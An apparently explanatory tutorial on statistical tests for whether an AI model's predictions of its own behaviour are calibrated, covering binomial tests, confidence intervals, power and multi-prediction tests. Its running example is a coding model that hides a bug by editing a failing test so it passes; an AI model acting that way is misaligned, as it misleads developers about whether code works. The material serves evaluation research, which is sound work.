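# Testing whether an AI model's predictions of its own behaviour are miscalibrated

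## What does it mean for a model's prediction of its own behaviour to be miscalibrated?

A large language model is a program that produces text, and often operates software tools, in response to instructions. It usually picks its words partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. A user can ask the model how likely it is to act in a certain way, then give it the same task many times and count how often it acts that way. The probability the model states is its self-prediction, which is miscalibrated if it differs from the actual probability of the behaviour. Even a correct self-prediction will seldom match the observed frequency exactly over a limited number of trials, so detecting miscalibration requires a statistical test.

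Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that tests of behaviour cover only a small fraction of the settings a model may encounter, and that long tasks with tools are expensive to set up. Asking a model to predict its own behaviour costs almost nothing, but the prediction is useful to developers only if it is roughly right.

Suppose a developer gives a coding model a program that fails an automated test because of a bug. The model can report the bug, or it can hide it by editing the test so that it passes. Before starting, the model predicts a 10% chance that it will edit the test. The developer then runs the task 20 times, and the model edits the test in 7 of those runs.

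Each of those 20 is a run, meaning one complete execution of the model in the situation, which someone scores yes or no for the behaviour. The observed rate is 7 out of 20, or 35%. It estimates the long-run rate, which is the probability of the behaviour and the value the observed rate would approach if the developer kept adding runs indefinitely. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) notes that, for coin tosses, even the existence of such a limit is an assumption. The developer wants to compare the predicted 10% with the long-run rate, but has only the observed 35% to estimate it from.

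### Calibration and the logic of a test

Calibration is a term from forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated at 30% if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Dawid calls this probability calibration, to distinguish it from the weaker requirement that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days. Similarly, a model's predictions of its own behaviour are calibrated if, among cases where it gives a behaviour probability p, the behaviour occurs with probability p.

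Those cases can be many situations or many runs of one situation. Errors can cancel across situations. If a model states 10% for each of two failing tests, and its long-run rates are 20% for one and 0% for the other, it is calibrated over the pair but wrong about each. The running example uses a single situation, so calibration there means a long-run rate of 10% on that task. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat calibration the same way for question answering. They compare a model's stated probability of answering a question correctly with its share of correct answers over repeated samples of that question.

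A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the data may discredit. Here the null hypothesis is that the self-prediction is calibrated. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. In the example, such a result is 7 or more edits in 20 runs. (A test that also looks for rates below 10% counts extremely low results too.) If the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for the others, a binomial calculation gives a p-value of about 0.002.

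The developer chooses a threshold beforehand, commonly 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. If the assumptions behind the p-value hold, the threshold limits how often the developer makes a false rejection, which means rejecting a prediction that was calibrated. Power is the probability of rejecting a prediction that is miscalibrated, and it depends on the number of runs and the size of the error. If a model predicts that it will show a behaviour 10% of the time, a test with twenty independent runs will usually detect the error if the true rate is 35% but miss it if the true rate is 12%.

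Dawid follows the statistician Ronald Fisher in reasoning that when a test rejects the null hypothesis, either the hypothesis is false or something improbable has happened. People often read more into a test than that, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to the misinterpretations. A p-value of 0.002 does not mean that the prediction has a 0.2% chance of being calibrated. Nor does a large p-value show that the prediction is right, since the developer may have stopped testing too early.

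### Right order, wrong level

A model can give higher probabilities to situations where a behaviour is more likely, an ability called discrimination, without being calibrated. For example, a model might edit the test at long-run rates of 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% in four situations, but state probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4% and 6%. Because the ranking is perfect, a developer could use these predictions to decide which situation to watch most closely, but would underestimate the number of edits by a factor of ten.

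A model's predictions can also be calibrated without discriminating between cases where the behaviour occurs and cases where it doesn't. Dawid describes a place where it rains every other day and a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain. The forecasts are calibrated because it rains on half the days, but they don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow.

For this reason researchers report the two separately. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families for their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. They measure overconfidence as the average stated probability minus the share of tasks solved. They measure discrimination as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a solved task had received a higher stated probability than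 a failed one; 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every model overestimated its success, but most still ranked the tasks better than chance. Blandfort and Pawar also separate the two, using the correlation between stated and measured rates for the ordering and the average signed difference for the level. The correlation does not measure level at all, so it is exactly 1 in the example with four situations.

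A calibration test compares how often a model predicts it will behave in a certain way with how often it does. If models understate how often they behave harmfully, as some experiments suggest, the test can detect this even when they correctly rank situations by how likely they are to behave harmfully in each.

### Choices, successes and answers already given

A model's stated probability can refer to what the model will do, such as edit the test, or to whether it will succeed, such as whether its repair of the program would work. Success also depends on the program, and the published figures are mostly about success.

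Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) treat the questions separately in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. In one example of a question about a choice, they asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the probability, over many attempts at a small coding exercise, that its code would call at least one function from a list of built-in functions. Its estimate was 0.92, based on the reasoning that calling "max" was the usual idiom, but only one of five sampled programs called any function on the list. The gap is wide, although five programs are a small sample.

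In another case, Zeng and colleagues showed the same model the answer key to a multiple-choice question and asked how likely it was to answer correctly. It stated a probability of 0.6, but gave the same wrong answer in all five runs. Because the model had seen the key, the question was effectively whether it would pick a particular option. Without the key, it could have predicted its answer perfectly and still misjudged its chance of being correct, by being wrong about the facts.

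Blandfort and Pawar sort their nine evaluations by whether the agent alone determines the outcome. Whether an agent makes a forbidden tool call depends only on its response, but its accuracy on exam questions also depends on the answer key, so self-knowledge isn't enough to predict it. A finding about how well models predict their success therefore does not transfer to how well they predict their choices. For instance, *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that recent models asked for their chance of solving a task before acting all overestimated it, by 13 to 38 percentage points on one benchmark. This result does not show whether the same models predict their choices well.

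Confidence in an answer already given differs from a prediction of behaviour, because the model has already acted and is only stating how likely its answer is to be correct. Barkan and colleagues call this after-the-fact confidence and note that researchers have studied it much more than confidence stated in advance. Researchers can check it by collecting many answers that received the same confidence and counting how many were right. Running the model again does not check it, because a new run produces a new answer.

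### Two meanings of 10%

Probabilities of single events are easy to misread. Dawid recounts a street survey in which Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Some thought three meteorologists in ten expected rain. A woman in Berlin thought it meant that 30 of every 100 clouds are black. The standard meteorological meaning is that at least a trace of rain follows on 3 out of 10 days with conditions like today's.

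A model's prediction that it has a 10% chance of editing the test can mean two things. It can mean that the model edits the test in one run in ten, or that there is a 10% probability that it always edits the test in this situation and a 90% probability that it never does. Both interpretations give a 10% chance of an edit in a single run, but they imply different results over 20 runs. If the model means one run in ten, the runs are independent and about two of them should show an edit. If it means always or never, the runs are perfectly correlated, so either all 20 show an edit or none do.

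Milder doubts about the rate lie in between. Dawid gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. A person might put the chance of heads near 0.5 before any toss, and nearer 0.75 after seeing 75 heads in 100 tosses. The tosses are not independent for that person, because earlier results change the forecast for later ones, but they would be independent for someone who already knew the bias.

The size of the effect takes a few lines of algebra. Write Y for the long-run rate, treated as uncertain, and score each run 1 for an edit and 0 otherwise. Given Y, two runs are independent, so both show an edit with probability Y². Averaged over the uncertainty, that is the mean of Y². Subtract the square of the mean of Y and the result is the covariance of the two runs, which therefore equals the variance of Y, as *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) shows. A single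 run has variance p(1 − p), where p is the mean of Y. Dividing gives the correlation between two runs:

ρ = Var(Y) / (p(1 − p))

This is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between the yes/no outcomes of two runs in the same cluster. A cluster is a group of runs that share something, here a situation and its unknown rate. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* uses the same ratio, the variance of the cluster means divided by the total variance, for data from groups such as villages. In *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, the clusters are seminar groups. A value of 1 means that all students in a group have the same grade, and 0 means that their grades are independent.

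If a prediction of 10% means that the model will edit the test in one run in ten, Y is certain to be 0.1, so its variance and ρ are both 0. If it means that the model will either always edit the test or never do so, Y is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Its variance is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the same as the variance of a single run, so ρ is 1. In an intermediate case, the model might assign a probability of one quarter to a long-run rate of 40% and three quarters to never editing the test. The average is again 10%, but the variance of Y is 0.03, so ρ is one third.

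| What the stated 10% expresses | ρ | Chance of 7 or more edits in 20 runs | Chance of exactly 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate of 10% | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| One chance in four of a 40% rate, otherwise 0% | 1/3 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 10% confidence in "always", 90% in "never" | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |

Seven edits are strong evidence against a 10% prediction if it means that each run has a one-in-ten chance of an edit, but they are unremarkable if it means a one-in-four chance that the edit rate is 40%. In the last row, the 10% reflects a belief that the model either always edits or never does. Exactly 7 edits is impossible under that belief, but the usual test does not reject it, because "7 or more" includes 20 and the p-value is therefore 0.10. A mixed result does refute the belief by showing that runs differ, but this doesn't settle whether 10% was too low.

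Even when the developer launches runs separately and none can influence another, whether they are correlated depends on what one takes as known. Given the coding model's actual long-run rate, its runs can be independent, but for anyone still unsure of the rate, they are correlated. Dawid discusses a parallel dispute in forensic genetics, over whether the genes of people in one subpopulation are independent or correlated, and notes that both positions fit inside a single statistical model. The 20 runs give a fair estimate of the rate in this situation, but the correlation limits what else they can show. If the 10% expressed doubt about that rate, the runs together test the doubt only once, much as one wet day tests a 30% forecast of rain. Testing it properly takes many situations for which the model stated 10%.

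The developer can also ask the model how likely it is that none of the 20 runs will show an edit. The answer should be about 12% if the original prediction meant that each run has a one-in-ten chance of showing an edit, and 90% if it meant a 10% chance that every run will show one and a 90% chance that none will.

### What to fix before the first run

Before seeing any results, the developer has to settle the behaviour, the situation, the wording of the question, the scoring, and whether the model may revise its prediction. If they leave any of these open, they can later choose, perhaps unknowingly, the version that makes the prediction look good or bad.

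It is unclear whether "edits the test" covers a run that loosens the test's tolerance, or one that disables the test but also reports the fault. Blandfort and Pawar avoided this kind of ambiguity in one of their evaluations, where a model plays an airline's booking agent and a simulated customer presses for something the rules forbid. They counted any consequential change to the reservation database as a violation, but not handing the customer over to a human.

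The situation can be one exact task or a class of tasks, and the rate may differ between them. Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to sit a statistics examination. Karl's risk of failing could be his failure rate across all his examinations, the failure rate of all the other students in statistics, or his own failure rate over repeated attempts at this paper, and the three will typically differ. For the coding model, the corresponding rates are its own over all failing tests, other models' on this test, and its own over repeated attempts at this test. The situation also includes the model's settings. Blandfort and Pawar treat a model with its reasoning mode on as a different subject from the same model with it off. They also acknowledge that they asked their questions with randomness set to zero but measured behaviour under other settings, and this mismatch can shift the level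 of the predictions.

The developer has to ask the model about the same thing that the runs measure. In one wording, Blandfort and Pawar asked about a class of situations ("Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" take the action); they also asked models to predict the outcome on exactly one item. Smaller changes of wording may matter less. When Zeng and colleagues reworded their questions in three ways for six models, the average score changed by at most 0.020. But single answers can change while the average over many examples stays the same, so this is weak evidence that one stated 10% would hold up under rewording. The developer should use one wording throughout and ask the question in a separate conversation so that it cannot affect the runs.

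Scoring can be mechanical, as with the database changes, or it can require judgement. Where it required judgement, Blandfort and Pawar used one fixed model as the grader. A second model graded that model's own behaviour, so that no model graded itself.

Last, a model may make a prediction once or revise it as it learns more. Barkan and colleagues asked models for a new estimate of success after every step of long programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they went along, so it matters which estimate the developer tests. A model that sees the outcomes of earlier runs can also revise its prediction between runs, and each new prediction is then about the next run, given the outcomes of the earlier ones. In the running example, the model states its 10% prediction once, before the first run, and never learns how the runs turned out.

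## How is one stated probability tested against independent runs?

If the coding model's 10% is a rate per run and the 20 runs are independent, the developer can calculate the exact p-value for the model's 7 edits using multiplication and addition. This is called the exact binomial test.

Suppose the long-run rate really is 10%. One way to get seven edits is for the first seven runs to show an edit and the other thirteen not to. Because the runs are independent, their probabilities multiply, giving 0.1⁷ × 0.9¹³, or about 0.000000025. Every other pattern with seven edits has the same probability, and there are 77,520 such patterns, the number of ways to choose 7 runs out of 20. The chance of exactly seven edits is therefore 77,520 × 0.000000025, or about 0.0020. For n runs and a stated probability p, the general formula is

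P(exactly k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

The p-value is this probability plus the probability of every result that would have been even worse for the prediction, from 8 edits up to 20. These results are included because with many runs any single count is improbable. For example, a model with a true rate of 10% has only a 4% chance of making exactly 100 edits in 1,000 runs, although no other count is more likely.

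| Edits in 20 runs | Patterns | Probability if the rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 77,520 | 0.001970 |
| 8 | 125,970 | 0.000356 |
| 9 | 167,960 | 0.000053 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000006 |
| 11 to 20 | 431,910 | 0.000001 |
| 7 or more | | 0.0024 |

If the prediction were calibrated, only about one in 420 batches of 20 runs would contain at least this many edits, so the developer rejects it at the usual 5% threshold. Five edits would have been enough to reject it, since the probability of five or more is 4.3%, but four would not, since the probability of four or more is 13%. No cut-off gives exactly 5%, so the test would wrongly reject a calibrated prediction 4.3% of the time in this case.

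The multiplication step needs independence, and with positively correlated runs this p-value can be far too small.

### One direction or both

The calculation above is one-sided. Its null hypothesis is that the long-run rate is 10% or less, and the p-value uses 10% because any lower rate would make seven edits even less likely. A one-sided test suits a developer who worries only that the stated probability of a harmful behaviour is too low. A developer who also wants to detect a probability that is too high needs a two-sided test, which can be defined in more than one way.

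*Two-sided Exact Tests and Matching Confidence Intervals for Discrete Data* (Fay, 2010) compares three definitions of a two-sided p-value. The first doubles the smaller of the two one-sided p-values, which gives 0.0048 in the example. The second adds up the probabilities of all counts that are no more likely than the observed one. This gives 0.0024, the same as the one-sided p-value, because no count at the low end is that unlikely; even zero edits has a 12% chance. The third adds the probability of the observed tail to that of a tail on the other side that is no larger. No such tail exists here, so the result is also 0.0024.

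The developer has to choose the direction of a one-sided test before seeing the results. Someone who chooses it after looking at the data is in effect running two tests, and can falsely reject the stated probability up to 10% of the time at a 5% threshold. For example, with 100 runs and a stated probability of 10%, the chance of 16 or more edits is 4.0% and the chance of 4 or fewer is 2.4%, so the combined false rejection rate is 6.4%.

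Twenty runs are too few to show that a stated probability of 10% is too high, because even if 10% were correct, there would be no edits in 20 runs about 12% of the time. Rejecting 10% as too high in a one-sided test at the 5% level takes 29 runs without an edit. A developer who wants to catch overstated probabilities of rare behaviour therefore needs more than 20 runs, whether the test is one-sided or two-sided.

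### The rates that the test does not reject

Rejecting 10% does not establish the long-run rate. To find a range for it, the developer can apply the same test to every possible rate and keep the ones it does not reject. These rates form the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) defines as the set of rates that a two-sided test with equal tails does not reject.

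A 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail. The lower end is the rate at which 7 or more edits in 20 runs would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which 7 or fewer would. Software can calculate both ends directly because binomial sums equal areas under a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. With k occurrences in n runs, the lower end is the 2.5% point of the Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution and the upper end is the 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k). For 7 edits in 20 runs, the interval is 15.4% to 59.2%.

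The stated 10% lies outside this interval, which matches the doubled p-value of 0.0048. The 20 runs therefore discredit the prediction, but the interval is too wide to show whether the model edits the test in one run out of six or in more than half of them.

The interval and the p-value always agree only if they come from the same kind of two-sided test. Fay points out that binom.test, a standard function in the statistics language R, reports the Clopper–Pearson interval beside a p-value that uses the second definition above. Suppose the model had edited the test in 5 of the 20 runs. The function would give a p-value of 0.043, so the test would reject 10%, but the interval would run from 8.7% to 49.1%, which includes 10%. Doubling the smaller tail gives a p-value of 0.086, which agrees with the interval.

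Across repeated batches of independent runs, at least 95% of Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the long-run rate, whatever that rate is. This share is called the coverage. The guarantee makes the intervals longer than good approximate ones, and Thulin shows that the average difference is about 1/n for n runs, or 5 percentage points for 20 runs. Shorter exact intervals exist, but they have odd properties. With the shortest, for example, a 90% interval can contain rates that the 95% interval from the same runs leaves out.

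### Why the normal approximation fails

Introductory courses usually teach a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

where r is the observed rate. This is the Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped curve. How many results count as "many" depends on the rate, and 20 runs at 10% are too few. The expected number of edits is only 2, and the count can't fall below 0 but can rise well above 4, so its distribution is lopsided.

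The p-value depends heavily on how the developer calculates it. If the standard error is computed from the stated 10%, seven edits lie 3.7 standard errors above the expected two, and the normal curve gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0001. If it is computed from the observed 35%, the p-value is 0.0095. The exact p-value is 0.0024, about 25 times the first and a quarter of the second.

A comparison of four 95% intervals shows that errors in the intervals are most visible when the count is zero. The Wilson interval uses a normal curve, but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed rate. The Bayesian interval treats all rates as equally likely before the data are seen, and contains 95% of the probability afterwards.

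| Interval | 7 edits in 20 runs | 0 edits in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 14.1% to 55.9% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 18.1% to 56.7% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 15.4% to 59.2% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 18.1% to 57.0% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

All four intervals exclude 10% when there are seven edits. When there are zero edits, the Wald interval has no width, so it excludes every rate above 0%, including 10%. A model with a true rate of 10% will produce zero edits in 12% of batches. With one, two or three edits, the Wald interval extends below 0%.

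Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models to measure how often each type of interval contains the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 sets of independent results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100). Even with 100 results, the nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by resampling the data, also fell short of their nominal level, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to it at all sizes.

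For a sample of 20, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that coverage, averaged over many rates, is 85.1% for the Wald interval and 95.3% for the Wilson interval. For 20 runs at a true rate of exactly 10%, a binomial calculation puts the Wald interval's coverage at 87.6%, and nearly all of the misses are batches with no edits. The Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage in the same case is 98.9%, more than the developer asked for.

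The choice of replacement for the Wald interval is partly a matter of taste. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds all the usual alternatives to Wald reasonable, although the Wilson interval's coverage dropped to 89% in one extreme case, with 11 results and a rate of 95%. A computer can calculate the exact sum instantly, so there is little reason to approximate when testing a single self-prediction. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but few developers will run one agent task thousands of times.

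### Stated probabilities of 0% and 100%

A model that says it will never edit the test is stating a probability of 0%. If that were correct, no run would show an edit, so a single edit gives a p-value of 0 and refutes the prediction at any threshold. Likewise, a single run without an edit refutes a stated probability of 100%.

A single edit refutes a prediction of 0%, so one misread log could lead the developer to reject a correct prediction. The 0% may also be rounded. If the model's actual estimate was 0.5%, one edit in 20 runs (p = 0.095) would not refute it, but two edits (p = 0.004) would. The developer can avoid this ambiguity by asking for a decimal place, or by deciding beforehand to treat 0% as "at most 0.5%".

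Zero edits are much weaker evidence in favour of a stated 0% than one edit is against it. A model with long-run rate p gets through n independent runs without an edit with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that a one-sided test does not reject:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 runs it is 13.9%. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is approximately 3/n. (The Clopper–Pearson interval in the table ends higher, at 16.8%, because it allows only 2.5% in that tail.)

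Medical researchers call this shortcut the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns that observing no harm in a trial does not show that a treatment is harmless. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* gives the same warning to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death. If the coding model made no edits in 300 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without an edit. If all n runs show the behaviour, the true rate could still be as low as about 1 − 3/n.

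### How many runs a test needs

If the model's true rate were 20%, it would edit the test twice as often as it predicted, but 20 runs would produce the necessary five edits only 37% of the time. To plan a test, the developer picks the smallest error worth detecting and then works out how many runs are needed to detect it with high probability. This probability is called the test's power, and a common target is 80%.

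The normal approximation gives a formula for the number of runs. Call the stated probability p₀ and the true rate p₁:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The constants are the points on the standard normal curve with 5% and 20% of the area above them. They correspond to a one-sided test at the 5% level and a 20% chance of missing the error. For a stated probability of 10% and a true rate of 20%, the formula gives 68.9, which rounds up to 69 runs.

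Under the exact test, 69 runs are not quite enough. The cut-off has to be 12 edits, since 11 or more would occur 8% of the time at a true rate of 10%. At a true rate of 20%, the model would reach 12 edits only 75% of the time. *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs* (A'Hern, 2001) lists the smallest adequate sample sizes, found using exact binomial probabilities. The tables are meant for early clinical trials, but the problem is the same. For 10% against 20%, they give 78 runs with a cut-off of 13, which has a false-rejection rate of 4.5% and a power of 81%.

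| True rate, if the model states 10% | Runs needed | Edits needed to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 270 | 36 |
| 20% | 78 | 13 |
| 25% | 40 | 8 |
| 30% | 25 | 6 |
| 35% | 18 | 5 |

The number of runs needed rises steeply as the error shrinks. Detecting a 5-point error takes more than three times as many runs as detecting a 10-point error, which is very expensive if each run is a long task with tools.

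Adding a few runs can noticeably reduce the test's power, a sawtooth pattern described in the documentation of the statistics package SAS. In the running example, this happens at the 80th run. With 79 runs, 13 edits are enough to reject the stated 10%, and the power against a true rate of 20% is 82%. With 80 runs, 13 or more edits would occur slightly more than 5% of the time if the prediction were calibrated, so the cut-off rises to 14 and the power drops to 75%. It is therefore worth checking the exact power at the planned number of runs, even after rounding up.

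Once the developer has fixed the number of runs and the cut-off, the test can sometimes end early. With 78 planned runs, it can end at the 13th edit, because later runs cannot reduce the count. A'Hern notes that stopping there changes the confidence interval, since the observed rate is then calculated from fewer runs. Recalculating the p-value after every run and stopping as soon as it falls below 5% is a different procedure that produces too many false rejections.

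### Showing that a prediction is close

Suppose the model had edited the test in 3 of 20 runs. The one-sided p-value would be 0.32, so the developer would not reject the stated 10%. But the Clopper–Pearson interval would run from 3.2% to 37.9%, and the same test would not reject a stated 35% either. With so few runs, failing to reject the prediction is only weak evidence that it is accurate.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by starting from the null hypothesis that the stated probability is wrong by at least a set margin. The developer chooses this margin beforehand, as the largest error that would be acceptable in practice. The prediction passes only if the runs provide enough evidence to reject the null hypothesis. Enough runs can show that a long-run rate lies between, say, 5% and 15%, though no test can show that it is exactly 10%.

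SAS implements this for a single proportion as two exact one-sided tests. Here, one null hypothesis is that the rate is 5% or less, and the other is that it is 15% or more. The developer concludes that the prediction is close enough only if both are rejected at the 5% level, which is the same as requiring the 90% Clopper–Pearson interval to lie entirely between 5% and 15%. The developer doesn't need to halve the threshold for running two tests, because wrongly concluding that the prediction is close enough requires both tests to reject, and the two null hypotheses can't both be true.

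Twenty runs cannot show that the true rate is between 5% and 15%, because ruling out 15% or more requires zero edits and ruling out 5% or less requires at least four. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the developer needs about 315 runs, by the normal approximation, for an 80% chance of passing both tests. A developer who cares only about understated harm can drop the lower limit and choose a looser upper one. If the true rate is 10%, an 80% chance of showing that it is below 20% takes about 83 runs by the same approximation.

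Like the direction, the margin has to be chosen before testers see the results, because afterwards they can always find one wide enough for the prediction to pass. The acceptable error also depends on the behaviour. An error of 5 points may not matter for a model's choice of coding style but could matter a great deal for hiding faults.

### Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds

One can use an upper bound on a binomial tail probability instead of summing the tail. Janson (2016) surveys such bounds in *Large Deviation Inequalities for Sums of Indicator Variables*, starting with one that Herman Chernoff published in 1952.

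Its derivation is short. Let X be the number of edits and t any positive number. The quantity exp(tX) is always positive, and it is at least exp(7t) whenever there are seven or more edits. Its average is therefore at least exp(7t) times the probability of seven or more edits. Independence makes the average easy to calculate, because each run contributes a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(t). Dividing by exp(7t) gives

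P(X ≥ 7) ≤ (0.9 + 0.1 × exp(t))²⁰ / exp(7t)

This is true for every positive t, so one can choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which here means exp(t) = 63/13. For an observed rate r above the stated p, the general result is

exp(−n × [r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))])

With r = 0.35 and p = 0.1 the bracket is 0.227, and the bound is 0.011.

Hoeffding's bound replaces the bracket with 2(r − p)², which is simpler and never larger. This gives exp(−2n(r − p)²), which is exp(−2.5), or 0.082, in the example. Bernstein's inequality, which Janson also covers, falls between the two because it uses the variance of the count.

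| Method | Value for 7 or more edits in 20 runs | Multiple of the exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial sum | 0.0024 | 1 |
| Chernoff bound | 0.011 | 4.5 |
| Bernstein's inequality | 0.027 | 11 |
| Hoeffding's bound | 0.082 | 34 |

A developer who relied on Hoeffding's bound would not reject the 10% prediction at the 5% level, although the exact p-value is far below 5%. For a given number of runs, the bound depends only on the gap between the observed and stated rates, so it treats 35% against 10% the same as 75% against 50%. Chance variation is much greater near 50%, so the bound is closer to the exact p-value there. For 15 edits in 20 runs against a stated 50%, the bound is still 0.082, and the exact p-value is 0.021. If the observed rate is instead a steady 20%, the exact test can reject a stated 10% after 8 edits in 40 runs, whereas Hoeffding's bound needs 30 edits in 150.

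For one stated probability and independent runs, the bounds are useful mainly for rough planning by hand. However, Janson shows that they still hold when independent runs have different probabilities, provided p is the average. In that case, the binomial tail can be too small. For example, if two runs have a 20% and a 60% chance of an edit, the chance of at least one edit is 68%, but a binomial calculation using the 40% average gives 64%.

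## How are many different self-predictions tested together?

A developer will usually want to check a coding model on many failing tests, and the model will state a different probability of editing each one. There may be time for only one run per test. One run is almost no evidence about whether that test's prediction is right, but many runs together can still show that the predictions are wrong.

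Suppose the model predicts a 5% chance of making an edit in each of 20 situations and a 30% chance in each of another 20. The developer runs each situation once, and the model makes 12 edits. If every prediction were right, the expected number would be 20 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.30 = 7.

The binomial formula needs the same probability for every run. When the probabilities differ but the runs are independent, the total count has a Poisson binomial distribution, which a computer can build up one run at a time. The total after a new run can be k in two ways: it was already k and the new run shows no edit, or it was k − 1 and the new run shows one. If the stated probability for the new run is p, then

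P_new(k) = P_old(k) × (1 − p) + P_old(k − 1) × p

For three runs with stated probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50%, this gives a 36% chance of no edits, 49% of one, 14% of two and 1% of three. For the 40 runs in the example, the chance of 12 or more edits is 0.028, so a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the predictions as too low overall.

There is also a normal approximation. Score each run y = 1 for an edit and y = 0 otherwise, and calculate

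z = Σ(y − p) / √Σp(1 − p)

The statistic z is the observed count minus the expected count, divided by the standard deviation the count would have if the predictions were right. Here z is 5/√5.15, or 2.20, which gives a p-value of 0.014, half the exact p-value.

### Why the total varies less than a binomial count

A tempting shortcut is to average the stated probabilities, which gives 17.5%, and apply the ordinary binomial test to the 40 runs. The p-value is then 0.037 instead of 0.028. The binomial count has a variance of 5.775, and the correct variance is 5.15. If p̄ is the average of n probabilities, the two are related by

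Σp(1 − p) = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(p − p̄)²

The last term is never negative, so differences between situations can only reduce the variance. In the extreme case, a model always edits the test in 10 of 100 situations and never in the other 90. The total is then exactly 10 every time, whereas a binomial count with the same average would have a standard deviation of 3.

The same thing happens when the differences are hidden. Suppose a model states 10% for a whole class of situations, and the developer runs each of a fixed set of 100 once. If the true rate is 50% in 20 of them and 0% in the other 80, the average matches the stated 10%, but the variance of the count is 5 instead of the binomial variance of 9. A binomial test of the average is then conservative, because its one-sided p-value is at least as large as the correct one for any count at least one above the expected total.

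This holds only if the set of situations is fixed. If the developer draws a new situation at random for each run, from a large pool with the same mix of rates, the count is exactly binomial. If the developer draws situations at random but runs each one several times, the count varies more than a binomial count, because runs of the same situation are correlated.

### Errors that cancel

The total number of predicted edits can look right even when every prediction is badly wrong. Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of making an edit in each of 50 situations and a 90% chance in each of another 50, but its true rate is 50% in all of them. Its predictions imply 5 + 45 = 50 edits, the same total as the true rates imply (25 + 25).

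With one run per situation, a two-sided exact test of the total rejects these predictions only about 19% of the time. Those rejections occur only because the total varies more at a true rate of 50% than the predictions imply. Adding situations barely helps, since the rejection rate levels off at about 24%.

In 1986 the statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed a test that gives each run a weight of 1 − 2p:

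z = Σ(y − p)(1 − 2p) / √Σ(1 − 2p)²p(1 − p)

The weight is 0.8 for a stated 10% and −0.8 for a stated 90%. If half the runs in each set show an edit, the 10% set has 20 more edits than predicted and contributes 20 × 0.8 = 16. The 90% set has 20 fewer than predicted and contributes −20 × −0.8 = 16. Dividing the sum of 32 by the denominator of 2.4 gives a z of 13.3, far above the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96.

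The weights come from the Brier score, the average of (y − p)², as *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) explains. Because y is always 0 or 1,

(y − p)² = (y − p)(1 − 2p) + p(1 − p)

The last term is the squared error to expect if the prediction is right, so Spiegelhalter's statistic measures how far the actual squared error is from the expected one. In the example, the predictions imply an average squared error of 0.09, but the actual average is 0.41. A large positive z usually means that the stated probabilities are too extreme, and a large negative z usually means that they are too close to 50%.

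Some errors cancel in this test too. If the model states 10% and 90% equally often and the true rates are 15% and 95%, the weighted errors average zero, but the total count will reveal the problem given enough runs. Predictions of 50% have zero weight, so they contribute nothing. Each test can therefore detect errors that the other misses. If all the stated probabilities are equal and not 50%, the two tests are the same, except that the sign may be reversed.

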